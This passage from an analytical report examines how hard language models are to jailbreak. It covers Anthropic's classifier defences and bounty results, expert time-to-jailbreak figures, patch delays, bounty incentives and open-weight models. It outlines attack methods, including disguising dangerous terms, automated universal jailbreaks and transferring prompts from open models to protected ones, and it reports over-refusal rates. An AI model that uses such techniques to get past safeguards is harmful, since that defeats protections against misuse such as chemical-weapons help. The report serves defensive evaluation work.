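The evidence that each design was harder to jailbreak than the last is weaker. If the final version were no better than the separate classifiers, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but testers build on their earlier ones. The tests also used different models and, for the later designs, different questions and rewards.

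No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for either of the two-stage designs. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers in a bounty program can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that exist.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87% from the original system, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final rate is still far below the prototype's 44%.

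Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two successful jailbreaks on a test of difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from its usual 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Such a drop makes a jailbreak less useful to someone who wants help with chemistry. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers may find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

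### How long experts need

Outside experts have also measured how long it takes to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. Still, the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

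The 40-fold figure compares two models on certain kinds of malicious request and is not evidence that all safeguards improved that much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. He says the team needed only about ten minutes for requests that companies had worked less hard to block.

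Participants in Anthropic's bounties needed longer. Four of them found universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers after an average of 27 hours, by their own estimates. The only universal jailbreak found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures exclude participants who searched but found none.

In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If people without the institute's expertise could use such a technique, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak would no longer be a good measure of safety.

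Expert hours also measure only the time it takes to find a jailbreak. Making the search 40 times longer delays the first success, but it does not slow the jailbreak's spread afterward.

### Patch times and private rewards

Public data on how quickly providers fix real jailbreaks are scarce. Shen and colleagues' three versions give only a wide range of possible fix times for 2023, and Peng and colleagues' benchmark does not measure response time.

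Anthropic's trial gives another rough indication of how fast defenders respond. Some successful participants had disguised dangerous terms with harmless ones, a technique that an exchange classifier is better at recognising. The final version of Cunningham and colleagues' system started running on real traffic in December 2025, almost ten months after the trial ended. But this deployment tested a complete redesign, and Anthropic may have blocked the particular jailbreaks much earlier by retraining.

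If someone who finds a jailbreak reports it privately to the model's provider, the provider can start on a fix sooner. If the finder neither uses it nor tells anyone else, the provider may have a fix ready before any attacker learns of it. Others can still find the same jailbreak on their own, so the provider has to act on the report.

It is less clear that rewards reduce public sharing. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of testing. The public trial paid an average of about $15 an hour, but all of the money went to four participants. A skilled person who expects to win may prefer a bounty to posting a prompt for free, but most participants earn little or nothing and may care more about their reputation on a forum.

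Anthropic's rewards also cover only a small part of what people share. Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks on subjects such as chemical weapons, while the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected were mostly general. Most of the accounts in that study posted a single jailbreak, and some of those users may only have been reposting prompts from elsewhere. A bounty might have more influence on the 28 accounts that kept refining prompts for months. But it could also encourage more people to search for jailbreaks, and some of them might publish what they find.

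Researchers could test this by counting new public jailbreaks before and after a bounty starts, for the subjects it covers and for others. If the count fell only for the covered subjects, the bounty would be a likely cause, although better safeguards for those subjects could have the same effect.

Providers can also learn from public jailbreaks. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic moved its testers to a new invite-only program in May 2025. It was also accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, if they revealed information related to biological threats. This lets forum readers warn the company, but it does little about prompts that circulate only in private groups.

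### Models that cannot be patched

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. They can publish a safer version later, but they cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also run a copy without any separate classifiers, and no provider can close their accounts or limit how many prompts they test.

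Attackers may hardly need jailbreaks for some open models. Shen and colleagues found that Databricks's open model Dolly answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak and 87.0% with one. Two other open models, ChatGLM and Vicuna, refused more often, but the most effective jailbreak prompts still succeeded 97.3% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. People had originally written these prompts for ChatGPT. If jailbreaks also transfer from open models to protected ones, attackers can practise on an open model, where no provider sees them, and then try the resulting prompts on a protected model.

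The UK AI Security Institute cites external estimates that open models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months. If that gap persists, a provider's safeguards can keep a dangerous capability out of reach for only about that long, unless developers of open models find a way to exclude it from their models. Faster patches protect the provider's own model during those months, but they can't prevent misuse of an equally capable model that people can download.
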